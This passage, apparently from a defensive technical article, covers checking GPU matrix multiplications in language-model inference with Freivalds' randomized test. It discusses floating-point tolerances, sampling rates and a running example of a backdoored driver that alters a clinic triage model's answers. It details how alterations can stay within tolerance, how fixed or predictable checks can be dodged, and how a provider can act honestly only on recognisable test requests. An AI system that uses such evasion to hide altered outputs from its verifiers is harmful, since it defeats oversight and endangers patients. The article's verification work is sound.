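| $r$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Does the check reveal the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
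| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (21, 50) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (40, 93) | Yes |

The check misses the change with probability 1/2, and in exact arithmetic it misses any change with probability at most 1/2. Suppose $C$ has a wrong entry in column $j$. The possible vectors $r$ form pairs that differ only in their $j$-th entry. Switching that entry between 0 and 1 changes $A(Br) - Cr$, so the difference can't be zero for both vectors in a pair. At least half of all vectors therefore reveal the error. After ten independent rounds, the chance of missing it is at most $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.1%.

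The verifier has to choose $r$ after receiving $C$. If $r$ were known in advance to be (1, 0), a driver could change anything in the second column of $C$ without being detected. The check must also run somewhere the driver can't interfere, such as on another machine. It covers only matrix multiplications, so the verifier has to recompute the less intensive steps in between. Otherwise, a driver could return a correct $C$ for checking and use an altered one in the next step.

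*Maverick* (2026), a design for verifying language models, notes that the check saves no computation when $B$ is a vector. This happens when a model writes a single reply, because it multiplies each weight matrix by one vector per token. The check does save computation when the server processes many tokens together, as when it reads a prompt. Because the weights are fixed, a verifier checking $C = XW$ can also compute $Wr$ once in advance and reuse it for as long as $r$ stays secret.

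### Why floating point weakens the check

On a real GPU, $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ rarely agree exactly, even without interference, because the two sides round differently. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) therefore recommends accepting any difference below a small tolerance. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes systems that instead convert weights and inputs to integers so that the check is exact. Integers don't suit the exponentials in a model's attention step, so that paper uses a floating-point variant of the check there.

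The tolerance is hard to choose at low precision. A classical formula sets it to $Ku$, where $K$ is the number of products in each sum and $u$ is the relative rounding error of the number format. The formula is valid only when $Ku$ is at most 0.01. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) gives $Ku$ for $K = 4{,}096$ as about 0.0005 with 32-bit numbers, 4 with the older 16-bit format and 32 with bfloat16. The formula therefore doesn't work for the formats that most language models use.

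Khosla instead measured the rounding error in 20,000 untampered bfloat16 multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, and set a tolerance meant to give one false alarm per million multiplications. The check caught 76% of single flipped exponent bits, short of the 90% target Khosla had set beforehand. It caught none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest mantissa bits, which change a number by up to about 3%.

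Much larger changes also got through. With Khosla's matrices, the tolerance works out to an absolute difference in a row of about

$$3.14 \times 10^{-6} \times 4.19 \times 10^{6} \approx 13,$$

while a typical entry of $C$ has a size of about 21. The clinic's alteration, from 2.1 to 1.6, was a change of 24%. The same change to a typical entry here would be about 5, well inside the tolerance.

Khosla's test always uses a vector of ones, which is adequate for accidental faults but not for deliberate tampering. In the small example, a driver could change the top row from (19, 22) to (20, 21). The row still adds up to 41, so the test misses the change. The random vector (1, 0) would expose it by giving 20 instead of 19.

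More rounds don't help detect a change below the tolerance. Veit tested Freivalds' check with 32-bit numbers on GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and Apple. With 20 rounds, it never detected changes of half the tolerance or less, but always detected changes of at least 1.5 times the tolerance. On an H100, ten rounds added 8.1% to the time needed to multiply 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, and about 1% for matrices four times as wide. Those checks ran on the same GPU as the multiplication. To guard against a malicious driver, the verifier would also have to copy the matrices to another machine, and a 4,096 × 4,096 $C$ alone takes up 32 MiB in bfloat16.

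Real faults can be just as hard to detect. Khosla reports that in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), a checksum test with 32-bit numbers missed the errors on 14 of 15 production machines whose hardware was known to give wrong results. The test apparently missed them because they were small compared with the matrices as a whole.

Cryptographic proofs of correct computation would give a much stronger guarantee, but they are still too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds to prove one token from a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 500-token reply would take about 15 days to prove.

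### How many answers to check

Checking everything may be too expensive, so the operator has to take a sample. If a driver alters a fraction $f$ of the jobs, and the operator checks $m$ of them independently and at random, the chance of catching at least one altered job is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^m.$$

With 3,000 checks, this gives:

| Fraction of jobs altered | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
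| 1 in 1,000 | About 95% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 0.3% |

For a 95% chance, the operator needs roughly $3/f$ checks, which is 3 million in the second case.

The formula assumes that a check detects every altered job it examines. If it detects only half of them, because the rest fall within the tolerance, the effective fraction is $f/2$, and the 95% detection probability drops to 78%. If one job in 1,000 is altered, a sample of 3,000 contains about three altered jobs. A check with a 1% false-alarm rate would also flag about 30 unaltered jobs, so the operator needs a slower, more careful second check for every flagged job.

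Which jobs are checked matters as much as how many. Suppose the clinic's model accounts for 2% of a provider's jobs, and a driver alters one in 1,000 of the clinic's answers and nothing else. Across all jobs, $f$ is only 0.00002, so 3,000 random checks have about a 6% chance of catching an altered answer. If the provider spends all 3,000 checks on the clinic's model, the chance rises to 95%. Operators should therefore sample each driver version, GPU type and important model separately.

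Routine tests can be worse, because they may never trigger the selection rule. If the clinic runs the same 3,000 test messages after every driver update and none of them triggers the rule, then $f$ is zero for the tests, and even a billion messages like them would not reveal the backdoor. The tests are still useful against broad rules and ordinary bugs.

The operator should sample live work, because it contains whatever triggers occur in practice. A separate machine in front of the GPU server can record each input before the server receives it, along with the answer, the random seed and the software versions. Later, it picks jobs at random and sends them to the second system. Because the jobs are chosen only after they have run, the driver can't compute correctly just for the ones that will be checked. Karvonen and colleagues warn of a similar trick, in which a provider handles recognisable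 test requests honestly and cheats on the rest. The second system will receive real patients' messages, so it needs the same privacy protection as the first.

Sampling isn't enough to catch a very rare trigger, so the clinic would have to check every answer that could do serious harm. This may be practical, because sorting a message takes a single pass through the model and the dangerous mistake is marking an urgent message "routine". The clinic could run every message marked "routine" through a second system with a different driver, and have a nurse read the ones on which the two systems disagree.
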